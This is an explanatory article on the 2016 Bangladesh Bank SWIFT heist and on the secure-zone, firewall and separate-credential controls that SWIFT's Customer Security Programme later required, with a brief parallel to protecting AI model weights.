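# The SWIFT Secure Zone: Separate Credentials for Payment Systems after the Bangladesh Bank Theft, and What They Suggest for AI Model Weights

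## How intruders reached Bangladesh Bank's payment system in 2016

A SWIFT secure zone is the separate part of a bank's network that holds the computers used to write, approve and send payment messages. SWIFT, the Society for Worldwide Interbank Financial Telecommunication, is the bank-owned cooperative whose network carries those messages. It requires the zone under its Customer Security Programme, which it began in 2016 after thieves stole $81 million by sending forged payment orders in the name of Bangladesh Bank, the central bank of Bangladesh. The thieves entered the bank's office network by email, stayed for about a year, and then crossed to the machine that sent the payment messages. They did not break into SWIFT's own network.

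The secure zone is meant to protect a valuable system when an intruder may already control the office network around it. AI developers face a similar problem. Their model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI model, are files, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Banks have used the secure zone for about ten years, and its design is a response to the theft from Bangladesh Bank in Dhaka.

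### What a SWIFT message does

SWIFT's network carries payment orders between institutions that already have a relationship with each other (Kabir, 2023, *Lessons Learned From the Bangladesh Bank Heist*). It does not move the money itself. Bangladesh Bank keeps most of its foreign reserves in an account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, usually with more than $1 billion in it. To pay someone in Manila, staff in Dhaka send the New York Fed a message asking it to send money from that account. The New York Fed uses Fedwire, the American system for large payments, to send the money first to a correspondent bank, a US bank that holds a dollar account for the bank in Manila. Fedwire transfers settle the same day and are often final once sent, which is important in Bangladesh Bank's *Complaint* (2019), the suit it filed in New York against the Philippine bank that received the stolen money.

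The receiving bank acts on a message because the network authenticates it, proving that it came from the sender's own SWIFT system and that nobody altered it on the way. This doesn't prove who was using that system. Only the sending bank can check that, and the receiving bank relies on it to have done so. Richard Dzina, an executive at the New York Fed, drew on this division of labour in May 2016 when he said that bank workers "acted properly" in releasing the funds, since the hackers had valid credentials. Reuters reported the remark in a story that Fortune published as *Bangladesh Police Blame SWIFT for Mistakes That Allowed $81 Million Bank Heist* (2016).

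A bank creates, approves, sends and stores its SWIFT messages with software called the messaging interface. Bangladesh Bank used Alliance Access, a SWIFT product that each customer installs and runs. SWIFT calls anyone who logs in to these systems an operator, whether they handle payments or administer the machines. The interface keeps a copy of every message in a local database and prints it or saves it as a file, so that staff can see the next morning what was sent.

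Before an operator can do any of this, a computer has to check that they are who they claim to be. The operator proves this with an authenticator, which can be a password, a token, a key, or even the hash of a password (the scrambled form a computer stores for comparison). In most organisations, one central system, the corporate directory, holds all the staff accounts and checks their logins, so a single account gives access to the PC, the mail and the shared files. This is convenient, but someone who gains control of the directory can get into every machine that relies on it.

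Intruders usually start on the PC of someone who clicked a malicious link, rather than on the machine they want. They search that PC for credentials that work elsewhere, perhaps those of a technician who once logged in to fix something. They use these to log in to a second machine and search again. Moving from one compromised machine to the next in this way is called lateral movement.

### From a job application to the payment machine

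The fullest public account of the break-in is *Criminal Complaint* (Shields, 2018), a sworn affidavit by FBI special agent Nathan Shields in support of charges against Park Jin Hyok, a North Korean programmer. Shields places Park in the hacking group that security researchers call Lazarus. The affidavit had to show only probable cause, a much lower standard than proof at trial, but it draws on forensic analysis of the victims' computers and about 100 search warrants covering roughly 1,000 email and social media accounts.

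The group's interest in Bangladesh dates from at least 7 and 8 October 2014, when someone using one of its accounts looked up several Bangladeshi banks and visited their websites. On 27 January 2015, a member of the group researched the email address of a Bangladesh Bank employee. The first emails followed two days later, when one account sent ten messages to sixteen staff addresses. Each came from a supposed job-seeker and contained a link to what looked like a résumé in a compressed file. On 23 February, the same account sent two more messages to ten recipients, including that employee.

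Between 29 January and 24 February 2015, at least three of the bank's computers tried to download the file. The users of two of them matched people to whom the account had written, and the third user's address was in the contact list of another account that the group controlled. Shields writes that the links "may have hosted" the malware that gave the group its first access, but he later concludes that the group did get recipients to download its payload.

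By March 2015 the intruders had moved within the network and installed a backdoor, a program that lets an intruder return to a machine at will. The backdoor could transfer files and run programs, and it disguised its traffic as TLS, the standard encryption for web traffic. Many monitoring systems are set up to let TLS traffic pass, on the assumption that they could not read it.

There is little forensic evidence from the next ten months. Bangladesh Bank alleges that the intruders spent the time exploring its network and learning which systems they would need. It makes this claim "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something a plaintiff believes but cannot yet prove. The preparations in Manila are better documented. On 15 May 2015, nearly nine months before the theft, somebody opened five dollar accounts to hold the stolen money at a Manila branch of Rizal Commercial Banking Corporation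 (RCBC), in the names of people who did not exist. Each account received a deposit of $500 and then lay idle.

The affidavit next records activity in Dhaka on 20 January 2016, when the intruders scheduled the installation of a second backdoor, which ran only in a computer's memory and so left little on its disk. About thirty seconds later, a firewall setting changed to allow outside connections on one port, and the malware soon began receiving commands through that port.

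On 29 January, a year to the day after the first job application, the intruders moved to other computers on the bank's network, in some cases from the computer that held the original backdoor. One of the computers they reached was SWIFTLIVE, which ran Alliance Access and was central to the bank's SWIFT processing. They tried to log in to it at least four times. They erased part of the evidence of these attempts, though investigators recovered some. In one attempt they used the name of a South American currency exchange business that the same group was also targeting. Bangladesh Bank confirmed that it had no account under that name. Shields thinks the intruders were running several intrusions at once and mixed up their victims.

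That slip suggests that the intruders arrived at SWIFTLIVE with login details to try, some of them wrong, and that the machine accepted connections from wherever they were in the bank's network. Six days later they could log in to the SWIFT system itself.

### The night of 4 February

The intruders chose a Thursday evening, just before Bangladesh's Friday and Saturday weekend, when New York's working Thursday was still ahead. The following Monday was a holiday in the Philippines for the Chinese New Year. The hour-by-hour account comes from Bangladesh Bank's lawsuit, so it is a plaintiff's version, but the bank drew on its own dealings with New York for the times and sums.

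The intruders logged in at about 8:36 pm. Between 8:55 and 10:30 pm they sent 36 payment orders totaling nearly $1 billion. The New York Fed rejected 35 of them because they didn't name the intermediary bank through which the money was to travel. The intruders filled in the missing details and resent 34 of the orders between about 11:30 pm and 1:00 am, apparently having lost one in their hurry. They logged out at 3:59 am.

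Most accounts, including Kabir's, give the number of orders as 35 and the sum as $951 million. The two counts agree if the rejected batch is left out, since the 34 corrected orders and the one that was complete from the start make 35. The New York Fed paid five of these, totaling $101 million, and held back thirty. The receiving side therefore had checks besides authentication, and these saved most of the money. They came too late for four orders of roughly $6 million, $30 million, $20 million and $25 million, which all left the account within 36 minutes around midnight, Dhaka time.

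Those four payments went into four of the five idle accounts at RCBC. The fifth, for $20 million, was addressed to a "Shalika Fundation" in Sri Lanka. Staff at Pan Asia Banking Corporation, the Sri Lankan bank that received it, noticed the misspelling and the unusually large sum. Kabir adds that they referred the payment to Deutsche Bank, which had routed it, and that Deutsche Bank stopped it. Bangladesh Bank got this money back. Most of the $81 million disappeared into casinos in the Philippines. In November 2026 the Bangladeshi news site bdnews24 reported that about $15 million had been recovered from the Philippines and $66.4 million was still missing.

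### What the malware did

In April 2016 the British defence company BAE Systems published *Two bytes to $951m*, an analysis of malware that it linked to the theft. Alliance Access ran a check before it let a program work with its database. The malware changed two bytes of the running software so that a failed check counted as a pass.

Once the check was bypassed, the malware could search the bank's stored messages for the forged orders, delete their records and change the amounts in balance reports. The bank automatically printed the confirmations that the network sent back, and unexplained ones would have exposed the theft, so the malware intercepted them and sent altered copies to the printer. According to Bangladesh Bank, the malware instead disabled the printer. The malware also reported to an outside server every hour whether anyone had logged in to or out of the SWIFT system.

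All this required administrator rights on the machine. BAE Systems found that the malware kept its files in the Administrator user's folder and ran its database commands with database administrator rights. According to a Reuters story carried by Insurance Journal, the company said the intruders had probably installed the malware after obtaining administrator credentials.

BAE Systems worked from malware samples that someone in Bangladesh had uploaded to a public collection, and it never examined the infected servers. Bangladeshi police said at the time that they had not found this malware, though their forensic work was unfinished. Adrian Nish, the company's head of threat intelligence, was still highly confident that the malware was linked to the theft, because it contained details of the bank's operations, including its SWIFT code, and had been built close to the date of the theft.

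The second caution is that the tool hid the forged orders, and BAE Systems wrote that it did not know how the attackers had sent them. The main sample has a build time of 11:46 on 5 February, which is hours after the last order went out, whichever time zone the programmers used. If that time stamp is accurate, this program cannot have sent any of the orders.

The intruders had two kinds of access. Administrator rights let them tamper with the machine and its records. They also had to pass as an operator of the messaging interface to create and approve a payment order, and the malware analysis does not explain how they did so.

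### The argument over blame

A dispute over who was to blame began within weeks. In April 2016 Bangladeshi police told Reuters that the bank had no firewalls and had connected its local networks with second-hand $10 switches. A switch connects the computers on a local network, and a better, managed switch lets administrators control which machines can connect to each other. The police blamed both the bank and SWIFT, which they said should have pointed out the problem.

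In May the accusations against SWIFT became specific. The previous October the bank had installed a new system for settling large domestic payments, and police said that SWIFT's technicians had made several mistakes in connecting it to the SWIFT machines. According to the police, as Fortune carried the story, the technicians:

- put the new system and the SWIFT computers on the same network as about 5,000 other central bank computers, which had access to the internet, when they should have built a separate local network
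- installed no firewall between the settlement system and the SWIFT room
- used a rudimentary old switch that they had found lying unused in the bank
- set up a wireless connection into the locked SWIFT room for their own convenience and left it running afterwards, behind a simple password
- left a USB port active on the computer attached to the SWIFT system.

The police supplied no evidence, and Reuters could not verify the claims, but a second central bank official confirmed the point about the USB port. A week later Mohammed Farashuddin, a former governor of the bank who led a government-appointed inquiry, told reporters that SWIFT "made a number of errors that made it easy for the hackers". The local *Daily Star* quoted him as counting thirteen missed security measures, according to a Reuters report in Fortune, *Bangladeshi Probe Panel's Chief Says SWIFT Responsible for Cyber Theft* (2016).

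SWIFT (2016) rejected the police allegations as "false, inaccurate and misleading". It said that it was not responsible for the issues the officials had raised and had no part in the decisions behind them. It also said that Bangladesh Bank, like any other user, was responsible for its own systems, "starting with basic password protection practices". SWIFT had told all its customers much the same in a letter of 3 May.

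Both sides had reasons to argue as they did. Bangladesh Bank wanted its money back and was about to meet SWIFT and the New York Fed in Basel to discuss it. SWIFT's business depends on banks trusting its messages. But the technicians did not let the intruders in, because the intruders already had a backdoor in the bank by March 2015 and the bank installed the settlement system in October. At worst, the technicians made it easier to get from the office PCs to the SWIFT room.

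The two sides disagreed less about the state of that route than their statements suggested. SWIFT did not defend the layout of the network, but denied responsibility for what it called "the bank's security issues". Shields's affidavit complicates the police claim that the bank had no firewalls, because it describes a change to a firewall on 20 January. He may mean the firewall program that comes with most computers and protects only the machine it runs on, in which case the two statements could both be true. The bank would then have lacked a device that separates one part of a network from another, which is the kind of firewall that matters for a secure zone.

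### How did they get the operators' credentials?

Nobody has publicly established how the intruders reached Bangladesh Bank's payment system. In a May 2016 letter to its users, SWIFT described a pattern seen in Dhaka and in a second case at another bank: attackers compromise the bank, obtain valid credentials of operators who can create, approve and submit messages, impersonate those operators, and hide the traces. How attackers obtain the credentials matters most for designing defences, but the letter does not explain it. In April 2016, SWIFT's spokeswoman, Natasha de Teran, told Reuters that "internal or external attackers" had compromised the banks' own environments, in a story carried by Fortune (2016). In mid-May SWIFT was still referring to insiders or cyber attackers, according to Fortune's *SWIFT says second bank hit by malware attack* (2016).

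The best guess is that the intruders used a key-logger, a program that records what people type. Kabir writes that they "reportedly" planted one and captured the passwords with it. SWIFT, describing an attack on one of its customers, says the attackers used key-loggers and screenshot grabbers to watch staff at work for several months, which would fit the long gap in the record of the Dhaka intrusion. But Kabir's account is secondary and was written seven years later, and SWIFT may be describing a different attack. The one it describes reached its last phase the day before a local public holiday, while the thieves struck Bangladesh Bank on the eve of a weekend. Bangladesh Bank itself alleges that the hackers used malware to steal credentials, including those for the SWIFT system, but does not describe how.

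It is also unclear whether the intruders impersonated one operator or several, which would help show whether the bank really had different people create and approve payment orders. In his summary of the forensic results, Shields does not explain whether logins to SWIFTLIVE were checked against the corporate directory or a list of accounts on the machine itself. Control of the office network may have been enough to open the payment machine if it relied on the directory, but the intruders would have needed something more if it used a local list.

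The evidence that might have closed these gaps was compromised from the start. The intruders had deleted logs. Raihan Uddin Khan, who led the police investigation until 2023, told the Dhaka newspaper Naya Diganta in June 2026 that his team had not found the crime scene intact. The bank did not file its case with the police until 39 days after the theft, and by then, he said, an unauthorised foreign IT firm and some local people had been inside. The article, *আতিউরসহ অভিযুক্ত ৬৪ জন*, also reports a draft charge sheet of some 10,000 pages against 64 people and organisations. Ten of those named are Bangladeshi, including the man who was then the bank's governor. Being named in a draft proves nothing, but the list shows that investigators have not looked only at outsiders. On 25 November 2026 the police missed the date for filing their report with the court for the hundredth time, and the court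 set a new date of 30 December.

### Where separation could have stopped them

What separation would have changed is an inference from this timeline. None of the investigators set out to test it.

A secure zone would not have prevented the downloads of early 2015 or the backdoor of that March, because a central bank receives job applications and sooner or later someone opens a malicious one. Secure zones are designed on the assumption that the office network may be compromised.

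The first real chance to stop the intruders came on 29 January 2016, when they tried to log in to SWIFTLIVE. If the SWIFT machines had been behind a boundary that refused connections from ordinary office computers, those attempts would have been blocked. The intruders would have had to find one of the permitted routes across, which are few enough for a bank to monitor. The police made roughly this point when they said that the SWIFT computers should have been on their own local network.

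Separate credentials for the payment system would have given the bank a second chance to stop the intruders, who could collect many office credentials during ten months in the network. Those credentials would have been useless on the payment machines if the machines' accounts had been in a separate directory and nobody had ever typed their passwords on an office PC. The same applies to the administrator rights that the malware later used to alter the records. How much this would have helped in Dhaka depends on how the intruders obtained the operators' credentials, which nobody has established. Separate passwords would not have protected against a key-logger on an operator's office PC if the operator typed them there. The bank would also have needed a token or some other proof that a key-logger cannot capture.

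Separation could also have cut the intruders' remote connection. They operated the SWIFT system from a distance, and their malware communicated with a server abroad. A machine with no route to the internet is much harder to control from outside, even for someone who has the right password.

If an employee gave the thieves working credentials or used them on their behalf, separating the payment system from the office network would have done little to stop the theft, because that employee already had authorized access. SWIFT did not rule out insider involvement in 2016, and nothing published since has ruled it out.

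## What the programme requires and where the secure zone begins

After the theft from Bangladesh Bank, SWIFT set security conditions for using its network, since it could not rebuild its customers' networks itself. Its Customer Security Programme requires every user to secure the payment systems on its own side of the connection and to state each year which of the programme's controls it meets. More than 11,500 financial institutions in over 200 countries and territories use the network, according to Deloitte's *80% of major financial institutions failed their initial 2025 Swift CSP assessment*. The rules therefore have to suit both a global bank with its own SWIFT servers and a small firm whose staff type payments into a web page.

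### How the rules have grown

The rules form the Customer Security Controls Framework. SWIFT published the first version in April 2017, according to Finextra's *Swift publishes policy guidance for self-administered customer security controls*, and then added a policy on how users should report their compliance. SWIFT's *Updates to the Policy provide further clarity and additional information* lists 16 mandatory and 11 advisory controls for an early version. Version v2021 had 22 mandatory and 9 advisory controls. Open Security Architecture's *SWIFT Customer Security Controls Framework v2024* lists 25 mandatory and 7 advisory controls, and v2026 has 26 and 6, according to Deloitte.

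The full list has grown by only five controls since that early version, while the mandatory part has grown by ten, because SWIFT introduces new controls as advisory and makes them mandatory later. SWIFT explains in *Reinforcing the security of the global banking system* that users get at least two yearly cycles to prepare.

SWIFT publishes a new version of the controls every July, and it takes effect a year later. Users then have from July to December to report against it, according to SWIFT's *Understand Controls*. They have until 31 December 2026 to report against the current version, v2026, which was published in July 2025. On the same timetable, v2027 was due in July 2026. SWIFT has offered assessors a "sneak preview" of v2027 and listed "CSCF v2027 readiness" as a topic for another webinar, but there seems to be no public account of what it changes. SWIFT has not written separate controls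 for attackers who use advanced AI. BDO's *Swift Customer Security Programme v2026*, a guide by an accounting firm that assesses SWIFT users, reports that SWIFT instead wants users to apply the existing controls more urgently and consistently.

SWIFT groups the controls under seven principles, and a control's number shows where it belongs. The first principle is to restrict internet access and protect critical systems from the general IT environment. Four of its controls draw the boundary of the secure zone:

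- 1.1 requires a zone around SWIFT systems
- 1.3 covers the virtualisation or cloud platform on which those systems may run
- 1.4 restricts internet access
- 1.5 requires a zone around other software that carries payment messages towards SWIFT.

An "A" after the number, as in 1.5A, marks a control as advisory.

### What is binding and what is guidance

Each control has a short objective and a brief statement of what the user must achieve, followed by much longer implementation guidelines. In v2022, the objective of control 1.1 is to protect the user's SWIFT systems "from potentially compromised elements of the general IT environment and external environment", according to the text Microsoft reproduces in its Azure cloud documentation.

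Users must meet the objective, but they may do so without following the guidelines. SWIFT describes the guidelines in v2022 as common methods and warns against treating them as an "audit checklist", because every user's systems differ. If a bank does not follow a guideline, the assessor has to consider whether the bank's alternative protects the systems equally well. Under the v2022 guidelines, for example, a bank reviews its firewall rules at least once a year. A bank whose software compares those rules with an approved list every night could argue that it exceeds this guideline.

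A scheme with so many different users must allow some flexibility. That flexibility also leaves much to the assessor's judgement, so two banks can both report that they meet control 1.1 with boundaries of quite different strength.

SWIFT puts the full framework behind a customer login. The v2022 guidelines for controls 1.1 and 1.5 are public because Securitm, a Russian compliance service, reproduces them. The v2025 control statements appear in the Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) SWIFT Customer Security Controls Framework 2025* (2026), part of a catalogue that maps security standards to one another. The statement of control 1.5 is identical in v2022 and v2025, which suggests the basic requirement has been stable, although SWIFT may have changed the guidelines under it.

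### Which users need a secure zone

SWIFT sorts its users into five architecture types, according to how much of the connection they run themselves:

- **A1:** the user runs the communication interface, the software that links a messaging interface to SWIFT's network, and usually the messaging interface too.
- **A2:** the user runs the messaging interface, while a service provider runs the communication interface.
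- **A3:** the user runs neither interface but has a SWIFT connector, a piece of SWIFT software that passes messages between the user's systems and an interface elsewhere.
- **A4:** the user does the same job with a customer connector, which is software from another supplier or a program that the user wrote itself.
- **B:** the user has none of these components, and its staff enter payments through a service provider's web page.

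*SWIFT CSCF v2023*, a guide by the Swiss security company InfoGuard, gives SWIFT's Microgateway and Alliance Lite2 AutoClient as examples of SWIFT connectors. Its examples of customer connectors include file transfer servers and middleware servers, which pass messages between programs.

A user's architecture type determines which controls apply. Control 1.1 is mandatory for types A1, A2 and A3, and control 1.5 for type A4. A type B user doesn't need a secure zone under either control. Outsourcing leaves a user with fewer systems to protect, but BDO stresses that the user is still responsible for the assessment and must obtain assurance that its suppliers comply.

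SWIFT created type A4 in v2021 by splitting type A3, and made control 1.5 mandatory for it in v2023. At that point the line between A4 and B depended on whether the user's software was a server, which waits for other machines to connect to it, or a client, which starts the connection. A bank with its own file transfer server was type A4, while a bank whose accounting system used a file transfer client to send payments to a service provider was type B and did not need a secure zone.

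This distinction mattered little for security, because an intruder who controls either machine can submit payment orders that no employee typed. SWIFT came to regard a client as about as risky as a customer connector, according to BDO's *Swift Customer Security Programme v2025*. SWIFT now calls such a client a customer client connector and classifies its owner as type A4. BDO writes that under v2026, only organisations that enter all their payments by hand can still report as type B.

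SWIFT phased the change in over two years. According to BDO, a user that moves from type B to A4 faces eight additional controls, four of them mandatory, but failing any of the eight could not make the user non-compliant in v2025. *SWIFT CSCFv2025* (2025), by usd AG, a German security company that carries out these assessments, lists the four mandatory controls as 1.5 and three that had been advisory for type B. The three cover administrator accounts, virtualisation and vulnerability scanning. Protection of client connectors became mandatory in v2026.

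usd AG's *Update to the SWIFT Customer Security Controls Framework* (2025) omits control 1.5 from its list of mandatory controls that cover customer connectors in v2026, although the company's earlier list included it. The omission looks like a mistake, since 1.5 has been mandatory for type A4 since v2023. Control 1.5 is the most demanding of the additions for a small bank, because a bank that never owned any SWIFT software may now have to build a secure zone around one file transfer program.

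### How control 1.5 differs from control 1.1

In the v2022 text that Securitm reproduces, SWIFT calls control 1.5 "almost a copy" of control 1.1. The main difference is that control 1.1 protects the SWIFT software and the equipment around it, while control 1.5 protects the customer connector and the machines people use to operate it.

Control 1.5 is also slightly looser about the kind of zone required. In v2022 a "restricted operational zone" is enough, roughly the separation that many companies already keep between the systems that run the business and the office network. Hösli and de Jocas confirm in *SWIFT Customer Security Programme*, an article for PwC Switzerland, that a user may build a new zone for its connector or reuse an existing secure one.

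Some banks have to consider both controls. A type A1 bank may run its messaging interface in a secure zone and a file transfer server outside it that sends payment messages through a provider. Under v2022, the bank must consider control 1.5 for that server unless it moves the server into the existing zone.

### What goes inside the zone

To draw the boundary, a bank first lists the machines that can create, change, sign or send a SWIFT message, and the machines from which people control them. Under the v2022 guidelines for control 1.1, the following belong inside:

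- the messaging interface and the communication interface, with the web pages through which staff use them
- SWIFTNet Link, the SWIFT software that gives programs access to the network
- the hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that holds the bank's cryptographic keys
- any SWIFT connector
- the jump server, the guarded machine through which operators on ordinary office PCs enter
- any PC that staff use only to operate or administer the SWIFT systems.

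Ordinary office PCs stay outside the secure zone, even when payment staff use them. They receive email and open web pages, which is how the intruders got into Bangladesh Bank. If operators need special SWIFT software on their own machines, v2022 lets the bank either give them dedicated PCs inside the zone or install the software only on the jump server and let them use it from their desks.

The back office, meaning the systems that keep a bank's accounts and produce its payment instructions, may also stay outside the secure zone. This is a large exception because payments start there. It is understandable, since a bank's accounting system connects to most of its other systems, and moving it into the zone would bring many of those connections along. SWIFT has begun to address the gap through control 2.4, which protects data passing between the back office and the SWIFT systems.

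Test systems are exempt in v2022 only if they are fully separate, have their own hardware security modules and can handle only test traffic. Otherwise they need the same protection as live systems, since an intruder could use them to send real payments. Development systems stay outside the zone and have no connection to SWIFT's network.

The bank also decides how large to make the zone. It can build one for the SWIFT systems alone or place them in an existing protected area, such as a zone for all its payment systems. A small zone has fewer machines to defend and fewer people with a reason to enter, but the bank has to buy and maintain a boundary for it. A larger one uses the bank's existing boundary but has more machines sharing the zone with the SWIFT systems.

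Under v2022, machines within the secure zone may communicate freely, so an intruder who gets into one of them faces no further firewall on the way to the messaging interface. SWIFT therefore wants every machine in the zone to have the same or an equivalent level of protection, including those that have nothing to do with SWIFT. Banks are also meant to remove anything the zone does not need for its operation or security, such as email.

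### What crosses the boundary

The v2022 guidelines call for a stateful firewall at the transport layer between the secure zone and the rest of the bank. It controls which machines may connect to which services on other machines, and keeps track of the connections it has allowed so that it can recognise the replies. Banks may add simpler filters, or firewalls that inspect the content of the traffic, but SWIFT does not consider either sufficient alone.

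The firewall should serve only the secure zone, though it may be a virtual one. A bank that uses one firewall for several zones has to manage it so that compromising it does not expose the SWIFT systems. The bank may also share network switches between the zone and the office if it configures them to keep the two sets of traffic apart. The second-hand $10 switches that police described in Dhaka probably could not have separated traffic this way.

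Anyone who administers the firewall can open the zone, so administrators reach network devices over a separate management network or another controlled connection. In v2022, their firewall logins also do not depend on the corporate directory. Otherwise, an intruder who had taken over that directory could log in as a firewall administrator and add a rule that opens the zone. The rest of the zone needs separate credentials for much the same reason.

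The firewall refuses every connection that the bank has not expressly allowed, and a rule that allows any traffic is not acceptable under v2022. SWIFT expects few kinds of connection to cross the boundary:

- traffic in both directions with back-office applications
- traffic in both directions with SWIFT's own private network
- connections from approved office PCs to the jump server
- outgoing administrative data, such as logs and backups.

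The guidelines put the word "generally" before this list, so a bank can add other connections if it has a reason. The bank logs the connections that pass through the firewall and reviews the rules at least once a year. If a technician opens a temporary connection for a supplier the week after a review and forgets to close it, it may go unnoticed for almost twelve months. The wireless link in Dhaka, as the police described it, was a similar lapse.

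Control 1.4 extends beyond the zone. In v2025, it requires the user to control direct internet access from systems inside the zone and from all operator PCs, including ordinary ones at people's desks. SWIFT explained in v2022 that an intruder can use a compromised PC to move to other systems on the network, or install software on it that takes commands from outside. The Dhaka intruders did both. The control statement allows internet access in line with business needs. The Secure Controls Framework matches control 1.4 with measures such as sending web traffic through an intermediate server that blocks dangerous sites.

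Virtualisation can also let someone bypass the zone's boundary. Many banks run their servers as virtual machines, several of which share one physical computer under the control of a program called a hypervisor. A hypervisor's administrator can usually copy a virtual machine's disk, read its memory or connect it to a different network without going through the firewall, which may itself be a virtual machine on the same computer. Control 1.3 in v2025 therefore requires users to secure the virtualisation or cloud platform, the virtual machines and supporting parts such as firewalls to the same level as physical systems. The control statement does not require separate hardware, so a bank may be able to run its SWIFT systems on a platform shared with other systems, but it then has to guard the whole platform as closely as it guards the zone.

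### An example: a bank with eight operators

A hypothetical small bank has six employees who handle payments and two administrators. It runs its own messaging and communication interfaces, so it is type A1 and control 1.1 applies. The payment staff work on ordinary office PCs and enter the secure zone through the jump server. The administrators use one dedicated PC inside the zone, in a locked room. The bank's accounting system stays outside the zone.

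The zone also contains a hardware security module and a small server that collects updates and makes backups. The bank's firewall could then work with six rules:

| From | To | What may pass | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six named office PCs | Jump server | Remote screen sessions only | Staff need to create and approve payments |
| Accounting system | Messaging interface, and back | Payment instructions and confirmations | Staff would otherwise retype every payment |
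| Communication interface | SWIFT's private network, and back | SWIFT messages | The bank has to send and receive payment orders |
| All machines in the zone | Central log server | Log entries | An intruder in the zone cannot erase the only copy |
| Zone's update and backup server | Backup storage | Encrypted backups | The bank has to recover after a failure |
| Zone's update and backup server | Bank's software update server | Requests for updates, and the files in reply | The systems need security updates but have no internet access |

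The first five rules fit the connections that SWIFT expected in v2022. The sixth does not, and the bank would have to justify it to an assessor. The bank has a good reason, because control 2.2 in v2025 requires users to install security updates promptly. It could instead carry the files in on a USB drive, but that is slower and has its own risks.

The administrators need no rule because their PC is already inside the secure zone. However, they cannot repair anything from home, so if the messaging interface fails on a Saturday night, one of them has to come in. The bank could let them use the jump server as well, but each additional PC that can reach it is another that an intruder might use.

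Suppose an intruder takes over a PC in another department through a fake job application. The firewall blocks and logs any attempt to connect from that PC to the SWIFT systems. The intruder has to reach one of the machines in the table first, and what they can do next depends on which one.

From one of the six office PCs, they can reach the jump server's login screen. Whether they get further depends on their credentials and the jump server's checks.

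The accounting system is more dangerous. It sends payment instructions to the messaging interface all day, and the firewall checks only which machines are communicating and by what route, so it lets false instructions through along with real ones. An intruder in the accounting system may therefore be able to send a false payment without logging in to the SWIFT systems. The bank needs another way to catch it, such as having a staff member approve each payment before it leaves.

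The update server is harder to exploit because it cannot start a connection into the zone. However, an intruder could place a tampered update on it and wait for the zone to collect the file. The bank can reduce this risk by checking the software maker's digital signature on every update before installing it.

The bank might decide that all this is too much for eight people and give up its SWIFT servers. If its staff typed every payment into a service provider's web page, the bank would become type B and would no longer need a secure zone under control 1.1 or 1.5. It would still have to restrict internet access on the six PCs. But if it later connected its accounting system to the provider to send payments automatically, it would become type A4 under v2026 and would need a zone around the program that sent them.

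## Keeping the zone's credentials out of the corporate directory

The small bank's firewall lets six office PCs reach the jump server. It can identify the PCs but not the people using them, so another system has to check who may log in. If that system is the corporate directory, an intruder who controls the directory can log in as a payment clerk from one of the six PCs, and the firewall will allow the connection.

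### What an intruder gains with the directory

In most large organisations the corporate directory is Microsoft's Active Directory. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Detecting and mitigating Active Directory compromises*, which six security agencies from five countries first published in September 2024, calls it the most widely used system of its kind. Active Directory checks logins, records which groups each person belongs to, and provides many of the settings for the PCs and servers that have joined it.

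An intruder with full control of the directory can reset a clerk's password, add their own account to an administrators' group, or push a setting that makes every machine joined to the directory run a program. The agencies warn that such an intruder can bypass other security controls and can often reach the organisation's cloud services.

Taking over a directory is easier than its importance would suggest. The agencies describe 17 common techniques and note that every ordinary user has enough rights to find and exploit weaknesses. In one technique, Kerberoasting, an intruder uses any account to ask Active Directory for a ticket to a service, such as a database. The ticket is encrypted with the password hash of the account that runs the service, so the intruder copies it and tries passwords against it until one works. Some of these service accounts have administrator rights over the whole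 directory. The bank's logs record only a request for a ticket, which employees' PCs make all day.

Intruders may stay in a directory for months or even years, according to the Australian Signals Directorate, and an organisation may have to reset every password or rebuild the directory to remove them. SWIFT lists "compromise of enterprise authentication system" first among the risks for control 1.5, in the v2022 text that Securitm reproduces.

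### What the rule covers

Under the central rule in the v2022 guidelines for control 1.1, also in Securitm's copy, a bank should avoid, "to the fullest extent possible", storing or using outside the zone any password or other authenticator that works inside it. SWIFT stresses privileged accounts, such as administrators'. The rule covers plain-text, encrypted and hashed authenticators, and the only exception is for encrypted backup files.

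Some Windows logins require only a calculation based on the password's hash, so an intruder who steals the hash can log in without learning the password. If the corporate directory holds hashes that also work in the zone, an intruder who steals them can use them to log in there.

The ban on using authenticators outside the zone is harder to follow, because clerks who enter through the jump server type their zone passwords on office PCs. The phrase "to the fullest extent possible" allows this, but the bank then needs a second factor or some other defence against key-loggers.

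The exception for backups lets the bank keep a copy of the zone's own directory, including the hash of every account in it, somewhere else in case it loses the zone. The exception does not specify where the bank should keep the decryption key. If the key is on an office backup server, an intruder there can decrypt the backup and read the hashes. The Australian Signals Directorate puts backup servers and backup administrators in the same top tier of protection as the directory's own servers.

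SWIFT also allows the system that checks logins to be outside the zone in two cases. The first is when the system is in another secure zone with similar controls, so a bank with separate zones for SWIFT and for card payments could run one directory for both. The second is when the system only filters connections at the boundary and a mechanism inside the zone decides who gets access.

A bank could use such a filter by having its clerks connect through a company gateway first. The gateway checks their office accounts and opens a connection to the jump server, which then requires a zone account. An intruder who controls the corporate directory can get past the gateway but not the jump server. The bank also keeps a record of who tried to connect.

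A bank has to check this for each application as well as for each machine. RSA (2019), a maker of login tokens, explains how to connect the messaging interface Alliance Access to an outside login server through RADIUS, a protocol for passing login checks to another machine. An administrator enters the server's network address and a key. If that server is in the office network and takes its accounts from the corporate directory, the payment software does too, even if every machine in the zone belongs to a separate directory.

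### A separate directory is not strictly mandatory

The guidelines for control 1.5 describe a zone directory most clearly. In the v2022 text, again from Securitm, SWIFT wants the zone to use an authentication system separate from the rest of the organisation's. For example, the zone's systems could belong to a "secure zone directory service" instead of the corporate directory. Control 1.5 was still advisory in that version.

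The mandatory part of each SWIFT control is its objective. The guidelines give a separate directory for the zone as an example of how to meet that objective, so SWIFT does not strictly require every bank to have a second directory. The v2025 statement of control 1.1, as the Secure Controls Framework reproduces it, does not mention directories. The framework does match control 1.1 with a measure that gives a zone its own directory and other IT services, but it rates the strength of that match at 5 out of 10, compared with 8 for network segmentation.

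SWIFT may have changed the guidelines since v2022. The v2026 guidelines still include the secure zone, according to Deloitte's *Swift CSP compliance*, but SWIFT's expectations now also extend beyond it.

*Requirement 1*, an Amazon Web Services (AWS) guide to v2022 that is now kept only for historical reference, takes a different approach to separating the secure zone from enterprise IT. It recommends a dedicated cloud account for the zone and treats the account as a hard boundary around the machines in it. Whether the credentials are also separate depends on who can log in to the account. The guide also describes a service that manages identities centrally across a customer's accounts. If those identities come from the corporate directory, an intruder who controls that directory may be able to administer the zone through AWS's own tools.

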